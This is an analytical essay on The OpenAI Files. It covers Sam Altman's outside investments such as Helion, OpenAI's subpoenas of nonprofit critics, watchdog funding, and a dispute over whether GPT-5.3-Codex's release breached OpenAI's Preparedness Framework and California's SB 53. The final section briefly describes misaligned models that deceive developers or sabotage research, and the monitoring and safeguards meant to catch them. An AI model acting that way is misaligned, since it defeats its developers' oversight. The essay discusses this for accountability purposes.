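The OpenAI Files inferred that much of Sam Altman's fortune was in OpenAI's partners, and that inference seems better supported now than it did in 2025. His stakes in Helion, Stripe and Retro alone come to about $2.6 billion, while Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion, according to Reuters. The two figures come from different valuations, and most of Helion's value depends on a plant that does not exist yet. Even so, the companies that deal with OpenAI probably make up more than half of his wealth.

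Altman has often pointed out that he owns no part of OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that he had said so to Congress and in interviews, and that a company spokesperson said he also did not hold the profit-sharing units some employees received. Reuters reported in 2026 that he held no direct equity in the company.

Altman's lack of a direct stake in OpenAI is a good answer to the suspicion that he wanted to end the profit cap to enrich himself through OpenAI shares, but it doesn't rebut the claim about his other investments and may even strengthen it. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier, a chief executive with a large stake in both companies would lose on his OpenAI shares some of what he gained on the supplier's. Altman owns about a third of Helion, so a deal that was too generous to Helion would benefit him with no offsetting loss on OpenAI shares.

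OpenAI's 2019 rule on conflicts would not have caught this, because it concerned stakes in OpenAI and did not mention stakes in the companies OpenAI does business with. OpenAI promised that only directors without a financial stake in its new for-profit arm could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. According to a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a new board pledged to deal with Altman's outside investments after he returned in 2023, but the problem "never went away".

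His testimony clarified what recusal meant in practice. GeekWire reported that, by his account, it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He testified that he was recused on both sides of a 2024 agreement that gave OpenAI the chance to buy future power from Helion, and that he did not sign it. But he also said he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it as a good deal. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while spending what he called "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power.

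Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) summarises the Journal's reporting that Altman asked OpenAI to lead an investment of roughly $500 million in Helion. OpenAI refused, but it obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity by 2035. Helion used that deal to attract other investors, although it has never supplied OpenAI with any power. This is evidence that OpenAI could turn down its chief executive, but also that his stake in Helion could gain from OpenAI's decisions anyway.

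Altman's testimony fits OpenAI's 2024 statement least well on the Reddit deal. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused him of leading the negotiations. Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He added that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. He could have taken part without leading, so OpenAI's statement may have been true, but someone who read only that statement would have underestimated his role.

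Altman also has a reasonable general defence. The Information reported that he had made around 400 investments over a decade, and anyone with stakes in that many technology companies will find some of them dealing with OpenAI. His stake in Cerebras, for example, was worth only $3.2 million, while OpenAI's computing deal with the company was worth $10 billion, so the stake is unlikely to have influenced the deal. Helion is different because it makes up such a large part of his wealth and he personally recommended it to the board.

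On 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest. Ten Republican attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI before it goes public. Both are requests for information, not findings. Separately, Elon Musk had accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does not change the list of holdings or Altman's own description of how he recused himself.

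The overlap between Altman's investments and OpenAI's business is now documented, and *The OpenAI Files* gets the largest holdings right. It is fair to call Helion a conflict of interest, since Altman had to recuse himself because of it. There is still no proof that OpenAI accepted worse terms to benefit him, and the Tech Oversight Project would need such evidence to support its accusation of "self-dealing."

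### How to check other claims

Anyone can check the rest of The OpenAI Files the same way. Writing down the narrowest version of a claim first helps, because the broad version often needs different evidence. For example, six people who worked with the Superalignment team can establish that it was short of computing power, but not what OpenAI will have spent on alignment by July 2027.

The next step is to find the earliest text and read all of it. Leike, the senators and Altman all restated the computing pledge without the words "secured to date", so a reader who relied on any of them would have the wrong amount. Later articles are useful mainly for what they add. Tech Brew's figure of 1% to 2%, for example, comes from the New Yorker, so it still depends on the same four people.

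It is also worth looking for evidence that appeared after June 2025, especially for claims that were labelled as guesses. The OpenAI Files labelled its list of Altman's investments a guess, so readers knew that it needed checking. The list had the weakest support of the three claims when it was published, and the court exhibit has since confirmed most of the examples that Field named.

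## OpenAI's subpoenas and the funding of its critics

Nine months before the list of Altman's holdings came out in the lawsuit, OpenAI used the same case to subpoena The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston personally, who had compiled The OpenAI Files. On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, to deliver the two subpoenas, each 15 pages long. Johnston eventually received both by email, Field reported.

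By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in its legal fight with Elon Musk. They were The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the consumer campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also sent personal subpoenas to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president.

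OpenAI had two recent reasons to notice the Midas Project, which had published the Files in June and, with Encode, organised *An Open Letter to OpenAI* in August. The letter drew more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston later complained that OpenAI had boasted of holding "listening sessions" with civil society about the restructuring, then sent legal demands to people who wrote to it about the same subject.

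### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted the nine requests the company had made to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them. Five concerned dealings with Musk or a few other named parties, while the other four were not limited to those dealings.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to dealings with Musk or other named parties? |
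|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Documents on coordination or communication with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution | No |
| 6 | All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it | No |
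| 7 | All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in the open letter | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on Musk's February 2025 offer for OpenAI or on any other bid | No |

OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" who had contributed funding, so a list might have been enough. But it asked for everything about OpenAI's own structure and SB 53, so an organisation with three full-time staff would have had to search its emails and messages. In the SB 53 request, OpenAI mentioned Musk's possible involvement only as one example of what it wanted.

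According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project requested all the group's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. The subpoena did not mention SB 53. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills: SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred the restructuring.

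### The risk to confidential sources

The request about OpenAI's structure was the dangerous one for Johnston's sources. It would have covered his notes of a confidential conversation about the restructuring, even if he had never published any of it. The open letter's organisers also held private information about its signatories.

Johnston originally complained that OpenAI's request amounted, "practically speaking", to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI did not ask for a list of names. The request covered only communications on the subjects OpenAI had listed, though handing these over would have had a similar effect, since messages carry names and dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* left out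 Johnston's qualification and reported that OpenAI had demanded all communications with such people.

A court can restrict access to documents obtained in a lawsuit, often to the lawyers alone. That would have been limited comfort to a former employee, because OpenAI's lawyers would still have learned who had talked. Anyone thinking of confiding in a one-person nonprofit now has to consider whether it could afford to resist a subpoena.

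### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk in April. In August, Malay Mail (2025) reported, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's allegations that he had tried to harm the company through press statements, social media posts and legal claims. Evidence that he had secretly paid groups to attack OpenAI would have supported those allegations.

OpenAI also had reason to look beyond Musk's own files. In February 2025 he had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and he reportedly tried to bring in Zuckerberg. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta objected to OpenAI's request for documents and said in court that it had never joined the bid. Musk's side said it lacked documents about the offer because communications had been mostly oral, so it was natural for OpenAI to ask other people for their records. The mention of the Future of Life Institute is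 also understandable, because the institute had announced a $10 million gift from Musk in 2015.

Kwon publicly defended OpenAI's subpoenas after Calvin described his on X. Kwon wrote that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. In a later post he added that other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that he thought it fair to ask who was paying them.

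He also defended the wording, saying that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. A group with nothing relevant could say so, he argued, and a subpoena does not accuse its recipient of anything. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) quotes Ray Seilie, a litigator who thought OpenAI was sincerely looking for links to Musk. Seilie said that if OpenAI had wanted to harass Calvin, it could have made him answer questions under oath for a full day, but it asked only for documents.

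Kwon's point about timing has some force. Musk first sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, and Johnston says The Midas Project formed roughly the following month. However, the group's first campaign was against Cognition, a start-up not involved in the dispute, which would be a strange target for an organisation set up to help Musk.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, O'Leary, speaking for OpenAI's position, also asked more broadly whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". That is a fair question for any watchdog, and for The Midas Project it has a more complicated answer than the question about Musk.

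### The replies

Johnston wrote that The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. The group had even said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Johnston told Field that any funding from Musk would have to be very small, because the group's tax filing, which OpenAI could have looked up, showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year.

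The filing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public version of an American charity's tax return shows its total income but generally not its donors' names. OpenAI could have learned from it that nobody had given The Midas Project a large sum in 2024, but not who gave smaller sums or what the group received in 2025.

Two other recipients had already answered the question about Musk. Before receiving its subpoena, Ekō had told OpenAI that more than 70% of its funding came from small individual donations and that it had run several campaigns against Musk. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said its staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them that the foundation had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI was entitled to doubt these answers, but it could have tested them with requests limited to Musk.

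James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected mainly to the breadth of the requests. He told Field it was "really hard" to see their relevance to the lawsuit when the supposed links to Musk were so speculative. A small group would face large legal bills whether it searched its records or asked a court to cancel the subpoena. He said such demands might be appropriate in a fight between two huge companies but were oppressive for nonprofits, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

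OpenAI's suspicions could be speculative. It suspected a connection to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, questioned Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. Encode had filed an amicus brief on whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest, and had disclosed information about its funding in the brief. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief. Page pointed out that all of the groups had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. He accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to relevant information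 from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these requests were neither. Page was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter, but anyone can check which groups filed briefs.

*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery (the gathering of evidence before trial) into Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it. Field quotes a judge who was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow such discovery, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was attempting "to drive through this opening".

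Mowshowitz used the judge's criticism to answer Kwon's defence of the Encode subpoena, but it supports his argument only indirectly, because the judge was considering evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI and his past plans for it, not what Encode or Johnston had to hand over. Still, OpenAI's lawyers had told the court days before that their requests about the bid were targeted and covered "weeks, not years", but the court stopped the requests.

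Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas in a personal capacity, writing that this was possibly a risk to his career. "This doesn't seem great," he said. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him over things already in the public record. He warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam considered the earlier exit agreements a worse crisis, but OpenAI had admitted the mistake and corrected it. Kwon defended the subpoenas.

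### Was it intimidation?

The requests about legislation are the hardest to explain by the lawsuit alone. According to Calvin, OpenAI sought his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while California was still debating SB 53. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin said the company had sent Newsom a letter asking him to waive the bill's requirements for any developer that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon noted that OpenAI tested its models with the federal government's AI standards centre, so the waiver would presumably have covered OpenAI. Encode's lobbying on the bill therefore mattered to OpenAI whether or not Musk was involved.

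Calvin also objected that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time to serve the subpoena. Kwon had a better answer to this objection, writing that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its normal vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving documents, and that the vendor had reportedly called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. A visit from a deputy is alarming, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

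Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told NBC News that the subpoenas were "100 percent intended to intimidate", though nobody outside the company can be that sure. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without hearing of a company behaving this way, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which he did not think would be much better. His explanation fits the breadth of the requests, but it fits Kwon's later statements less well, since Kwon had time to read the requests and still defended them.

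The better-supported criticism is that OpenAI asked for far more than it needed. It had a reason to ask whether Musk was behind its critics, and five of its nine requests to Encode dealt with that. But nothing in Kwon's explanation shows why the company needed everything a nonprofit had written about OpenAI's structure or a state bill.

### What the subpoenas cost and how the case ended

Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. It sent OpenAI a written objection to handing over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account is compatible with this. He wrote that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, he wrote, but discovery had closed, "and that's that". Kwon offered no evidence that Musk had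 funded Encode or The Midas Project.

Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. By October he had avoided handing over the full set of documents. Every insurer he approached for coverage against legal costs turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He argued that making a group uninsurable is "another way of constraining speech".

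This is Johnston's account, and the other insurers may have had different reasons. A tiny organisation that campaigns against rich companies is already a poor risk, and some institutional funders had told him in 2024 that his work carried too much legal and reputational risk for them to support. But one insurer named the dispute, which is fairly direct evidence that the subpoena made it harder to get insurance, whatever OpenAI had intended.

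Journalists sometimes made the episode sound more dramatic than it was. The headline of Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* described a man delivering a subpoena as company representatives making threats. Landymore also dated Johnston's subpoena to October instead of August. Bell worried that coverage of the subpoenas would distract people from the restructuring, including the question of how much of the new company the nonprofit would own. OpenAI completed the restructuring eight days after Field's article appeared.

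Musk's suit went to trial the following spring. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took only two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was unanimous, according to DW. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its original mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Free Press Journal reported.

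### Who paid The Midas Project

The Midas Project had published some of the information OpenAI sought about its funders well before the subpoena. In late 2024 Johnston asked for money on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. In answers to questions there, The Midas Project said that individual donors had supplied most of its money so far and that its biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough to last about a year.

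Johnston had asked the fund for a basic amount of $150,000 and received about a fifth of it. He did not know why the fund had not given more, and he still wanted the remaining $119,000. He hoped to hire a second full-time employee, which he thought would cost as little as $30,000. Without more money, he could pay his own salary and not much else.

The grant was large for such a small group. If the fund paid it in 2024, it made up more than 40% of that year's income, which was under $75,000. Johnston then spent about a year collecting material for the Files. His salary took up most of the budget, so the grant probably helped support him during that work, even if the fund did not give it for that purpose.

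Most of the fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2021, Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first major funding round, which raised $124 million. So the biggest institutional grant that The Midas Project had disclosed came from a fund financed largely by an investor in one of OpenAI's main competitors.

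The grant did not break The Midas Project's rule against gifts from the companies it monitors or their leaders, because it came from an investor. The group also reserves the right to decline any gift that "could reasonably compromise" its independence or the appearance of it. Someone could argue that the grant met that description, but the group decides for itself when to decline such gifts.

The Files state that their compilers received no funding, assistance, editorial direction or "support of any kind" from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor, as Field reported when the Files came out. The grant does not make that statement false, because Tallinn's philanthropy is separate from Anthropic. There is no sign that either he or the company influenced what Johnston wrote. Tallinn and Johnston share the same fears about AI, which is enough to explain the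 grant without a commercial motive.

But a reader could easily take the statement to mean that nobody with money in a competitor had helped pay for the work, which is probably untrue. The compilers could have prevented this misunderstanding by naming the fund and disclosing Tallinn's investment in one sentence. OpenAI was wrong about Musk, as far as anyone has shown, but O'Leary's question about equity stakes was a good one. Anyone could have answered much of it from Johnston's appeal and Anthropic's announcement, without a subpoena.

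### The Tech Oversight Project's funders

In June 2025, when the Files appeared, the Tech Oversight Project stated on its website that all its funding came from like-minded philanthropies, including Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action. It also disclosed working on one-off public projects with DuckDuckGo and Proton, two smaller technology companies.

By February 2026 the Tech Oversight Project had replaced this with a line describing the group as "proudly supported by everyday people", without naming a funder. It does accept donations from the public through ActBlue Civics, part of a fundraising platform popular with Democratic candidates and progressive groups. Small donors may have become more important to its budget, but that is no reason to remove the names of the philanthropies, which its website listed in 2025.

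The Tech Oversight Project's political ties are easy to find. Sacha Haworth, who runs it, has worked for the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of progressive groups, describes Omidyar Network as the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It says Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who advised Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, leads the Economic Security Project. InfluenceWatch also calls some of the online safety measures the Tech Oversight Project supports "censorship", but readers can rely on the group's own June 2025 statement for information about its funders.

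By October 2025, the Tech Oversight Project had not reported receiving a subpoena, although it had published the Files jointly with The Midas Project. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not pursue everyone connected with the Files. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated wish to find out who was funding its critics, since the Tech Oversight Project had more obvious institutional backing than The Midas Project.

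### Four charges of partisanship

OpenAI suspected that its critics were working for Musk, but the evidence suggests that The Midas Project was not. In May 2025, three months before the subpoena, the group drew attention to a safety deadline missed by Musk's company xAI. The group and Musk both wanted to stop OpenAI's original restructuring plan, but that doesn't show that they coordinated. Musk did use the controversy over the subpoenas to attack OpenAI, writing on X that it "was built on a lie" in a post that got almost 30 million views.

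There are stronger grounds for suspecting that The Midas Project favours Anthropic. Tallinn's money helped support the group, and its Seoul tracker gave Anthropic the best grade. But that grade was only a B-, and Stein-Perlman, who had no funding for AI Lab Watch, also ranked Anthropic first, while the White House study ranked it second. Johnston's decision to spend a year on OpenAI is harder to assess. OpenAI was an obvious subject because it had begun as a nonprofit, made unusually grand promises and was trying to change its structure. However, the Files don't show whether Anthropic would have fared any better under a year of the same scrutiny.

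The charge of party politics applies mainly to the Tech Oversight Project. Its director's background and its funders may well influence which companies it campaigns against and what it demands of them, but they explain less of the overall criticism of OpenAI, some of which came from Republican officials.

Some opponents of AI regulation make the wider accusation that donors from one school of AI safety fund both the criticism and the journalism about it. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that fellowships funded through an organisation called Tarbell placed early-career journalists at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg and Vox Media, the parent company of The Verge. According to Semafor, the fellows have complete editorial independence and work under the outlets' own editors. OpenAI had complained about NBC's article on the subpoenas that October, but declined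 to discuss its complaints with Semafor.

NBC and The Verge did much of the reporting on the subpoenas, so it is reasonable to want to know about the fellowships. But the most important evidence came from Kwon, who posted the requests himself. Readers can judge their breadth from OpenAI's own wording.

The accusation is partly right about The Midas Project, whose founder and best-known institutional backer both worry about catastrophes caused by AI, but it poorly describes the much broader opposition to the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation was concerned about charitable assets that it said belonged to the public, and Ekō campaigns against many large companies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz describes as no friend to AI safety advocates, also told Kwon that the subpoena's text did not support Kwon's claims about it.

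### What a funder can influence

A funder's interests are more likely to affect what a compiler looks for than whether a quotation is accurate. Anyone can check the wording of OpenAI's 2019 assurance, regardless of who paid Johnston's salary. It is much harder to notice promises that a compiler never examined or companies that no report covered. A donor with a stake in a competitor could influence this selection without asking for anything improper, just by funding a group that already planned to investigate OpenAI.

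Musk's lawyers are an extreme example. Few people had a stronger interest in embarrassing Altman, yet their list of his holdings is the most authoritative because they had to present it in court, where Altman's lawyers could challenge any mistake. But they had little reason to draw attention to evidence in his favour, such as OpenAI's reported refusal to lead the investment in Helion, so even an accurate list might leave out something a fair reader would want to know.

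Knowing who funded the compiler is more useful for judging claims based on private conversations than for judging selective quotation, because readers can check only the quotations against the originals. To assess the choice of subject, readers can compare compilations with different backers, such as the Files and the White House study.

Watchdogs could disclose more about their funding without exposing every donor. They could name any institution that provides more than, say, a tenth of their annual income, and disclose whether it or its main donors have invested in an AI company. Individuals who give small amounts could stay anonymous, which matters when a company has already tried to obtain their names. The Midas Project says whose money it refuses, but a regular list of its institutional funders would be more informative.

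## The accusation that GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's own safety rules

In February 2026 The Midas Project, which had previously recorded and graded companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 in its handling of a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group less than six months earlier. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after the model's release, and wrote that the case might become the first test of the law.

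### The steps of the argument

The Midas Project based its accusation on the duty to comply with a published framework. OpenAI's framework was the Preparedness Framework, and in the reply Nolan reported, the company did not argue that SB 53 excluded it.

Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the model's release. OpenAI was more guarded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's sets of hacking tests. Although the rating was precautionary, OpenAI called the safeguards that go with it "a necessary precaution".

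Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High rating for cybersecurity brings four requirements. The table sets them beside what OpenAI reported doing.

| Requirement | When it applies | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | No condition stated | Layered protection against theft of the model |
| Safeguards against misuse | External deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, identity checks for some users |
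| Safeguards against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring of internal use after the fact |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | No condition stated | $10 million in credits for defensive work, a free security tool for some open-source projects |

The dispute is about the third row. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Such a model could do damage inside OpenAI before any customer used it, which is why the requirement covers internal use. Nolan reported the charge as a failure to put the safeguards in place before deployment, and most of the argument was about the release. But if OpenAI's staff were already using the model on a large scale, the duty began before 5 February. OpenAI did not argue that its internal use was too small to count.

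The Midas Project could use OpenAI's own words for the last step, that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring looked at a model's actions only afterwards, and so did not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". A Safeguards Report is the document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the group's newsletter, Model Republic, contrasted this admission, which appears on page 29, with the document's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. Anyone who read only the introduction would have thought that all the safeguards were in place. However, OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document, so it is hard to argue that the company was hiding it.

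### OpenAI's answer and the replies

OpenAI answered the charge before anyone had made it publicly. It wrote in a note in the system card, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It said readers could think that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability required the safeguards, but that it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

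A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI felt confident it was obeying SB 53 and similar laws on frontier AI. According to the spokesperson, GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability and should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Tyler Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had also subpoenaed, read the documents and found no ambiguity. He wrote that the company appeared to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan".

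### Testing both readings against the text

The framework's main table has one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the risk column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that attackers could use the model to carry out many more attacks. It also wrote that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's own restraints might leave the company unable to manage any of its other risks. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and referred readers to Appendix C.2 for details. It did not mention autonomy in that column. In its 2026 note, OpenAI applied the risk column's phrase about autonomy to the safeguard.

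This reading of the table has some basis. Safeguards are supposed to address risks, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself depends on autonomy. OpenAI also headed the column "guidelines". Ten months earlier, Stein-Perlman (2025), who had no stake in the later dispute, summarised the rule in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* much as The Midas Project did, but added "probably".

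The rest of the document mostly supports The Midas Project's reading. When OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it did so in the safeguards column, as with "external deployment" for misuse. It could have added autonomy there too.

Appendix C.2, which the disputed clause refers to, is stronger evidence. It lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model cannot act on its own in the way OpenAI fears. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it.

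Another passage seems to support the accusation but is less clear. In the long-range autonomy row of a second table, OpenAI wrote that it would require a misalignment safeguards report if a model had High capabilities in any tracked category. Taken alone, this would cover GPT-5.3-Codex twice, because OpenAI also rated it High for biology. But the column is headed "Potential response", and each entry may apply only to models with the ability named in its row. Otherwise OpenAI would have needed such a report since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High for biology.

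The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better, though OpenAI's explanation of what it meant is plausible. A company that writes its own rules can fairly be held to what it published, especially when the law lets it publish a change and a justification. OpenAI did not present its note as an amendment to the framework.

### How good was the evidence on autonomy?

Even on its critics' reading of the wording, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's demanding definition, a model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out, without direction, a sequence of actions sufficient for something as serious as a major cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary.

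OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust tests for autonomy nor a settled threshold for it. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line. Using proxies did not itself break the rules, since the framework also describes OpenAI's routine automated tests as proxies. But OpenAI sets in advance the score on those tests that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Without a settled threshold for autonomy, it is unclear what result would have required the safeguards.

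The results in the system card point in both directions:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
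- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of challenges that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. It solved none of them.

None of this shows or rules out that the model met OpenAI's definition. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result shows OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, but a model can lead without reaching the level the framework describes.

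Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI should have assumed the ability was present if it could not rule it out. He had praised the company for taking this approach to hacking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also investigated and found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. After Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic's ad hoc reasoning about the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Calvin asked why the criticism did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's decision on autonomy.

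The critics are right that OpenAI was more cautious about one uncertainty than the other, but this is weaker evidence of a breach than the argument from Appendix C.2. The framework has no general rule that OpenAI must assume a model has every ability OpenAI cannot rule out, and it sets no High level for autonomy.

A more serious problem with OpenAI's reading is that it would let the company postpone the safeguards for as long as it takes to develop a settled test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI committed in April 2025 to work on measuring this ability, and ten months later it was still using substitutes.

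It is therefore more likely than not that OpenAI failed to follow its framework as written. Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI might be in compliance. That is too strong, because the link between the two columns is a credible argument, though the weaker one. An investigator might also find internal records that show what OpenAI intended in 2025 or how it used the model before release. The good-faith exception in SB 53 would not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not the duty to follow the framework.

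### How the press handled the charge

Fortune changed Nolan's article the day it appeared. It rewrote the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's denial higher, and explained that OpenAI had meant its note in the system card to clarify ambiguous language. An update at the end of the article lists these changes but does not give the original headline.

A copy on another website, Allmind, probably preserves Fortune's earlier headline, which begins *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law* and ends with "watchdog claims". Both versions attribute the charge to a watchdog, but someone skimming the earlier one would notice the alleged violation and might miss the attribution. Fortune was right to change the headline, since no authority had made a finding, but readers who saw only the copy would not have seen the new version.

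Other coverage was false. *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case*, an article on an obscure website, describes a complaint by an organisation called CAIA and fines of up to $25 million per violation, although the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. A reader who has the statute can quickly spot the wrong figure, but The Midas Project could easily be blamed for claims it never made.

### What followed

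Any penalty would have to come through California's attorney general. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Nolan returned to the dispute in July, giving both sides' positions and mentioning no official finding.

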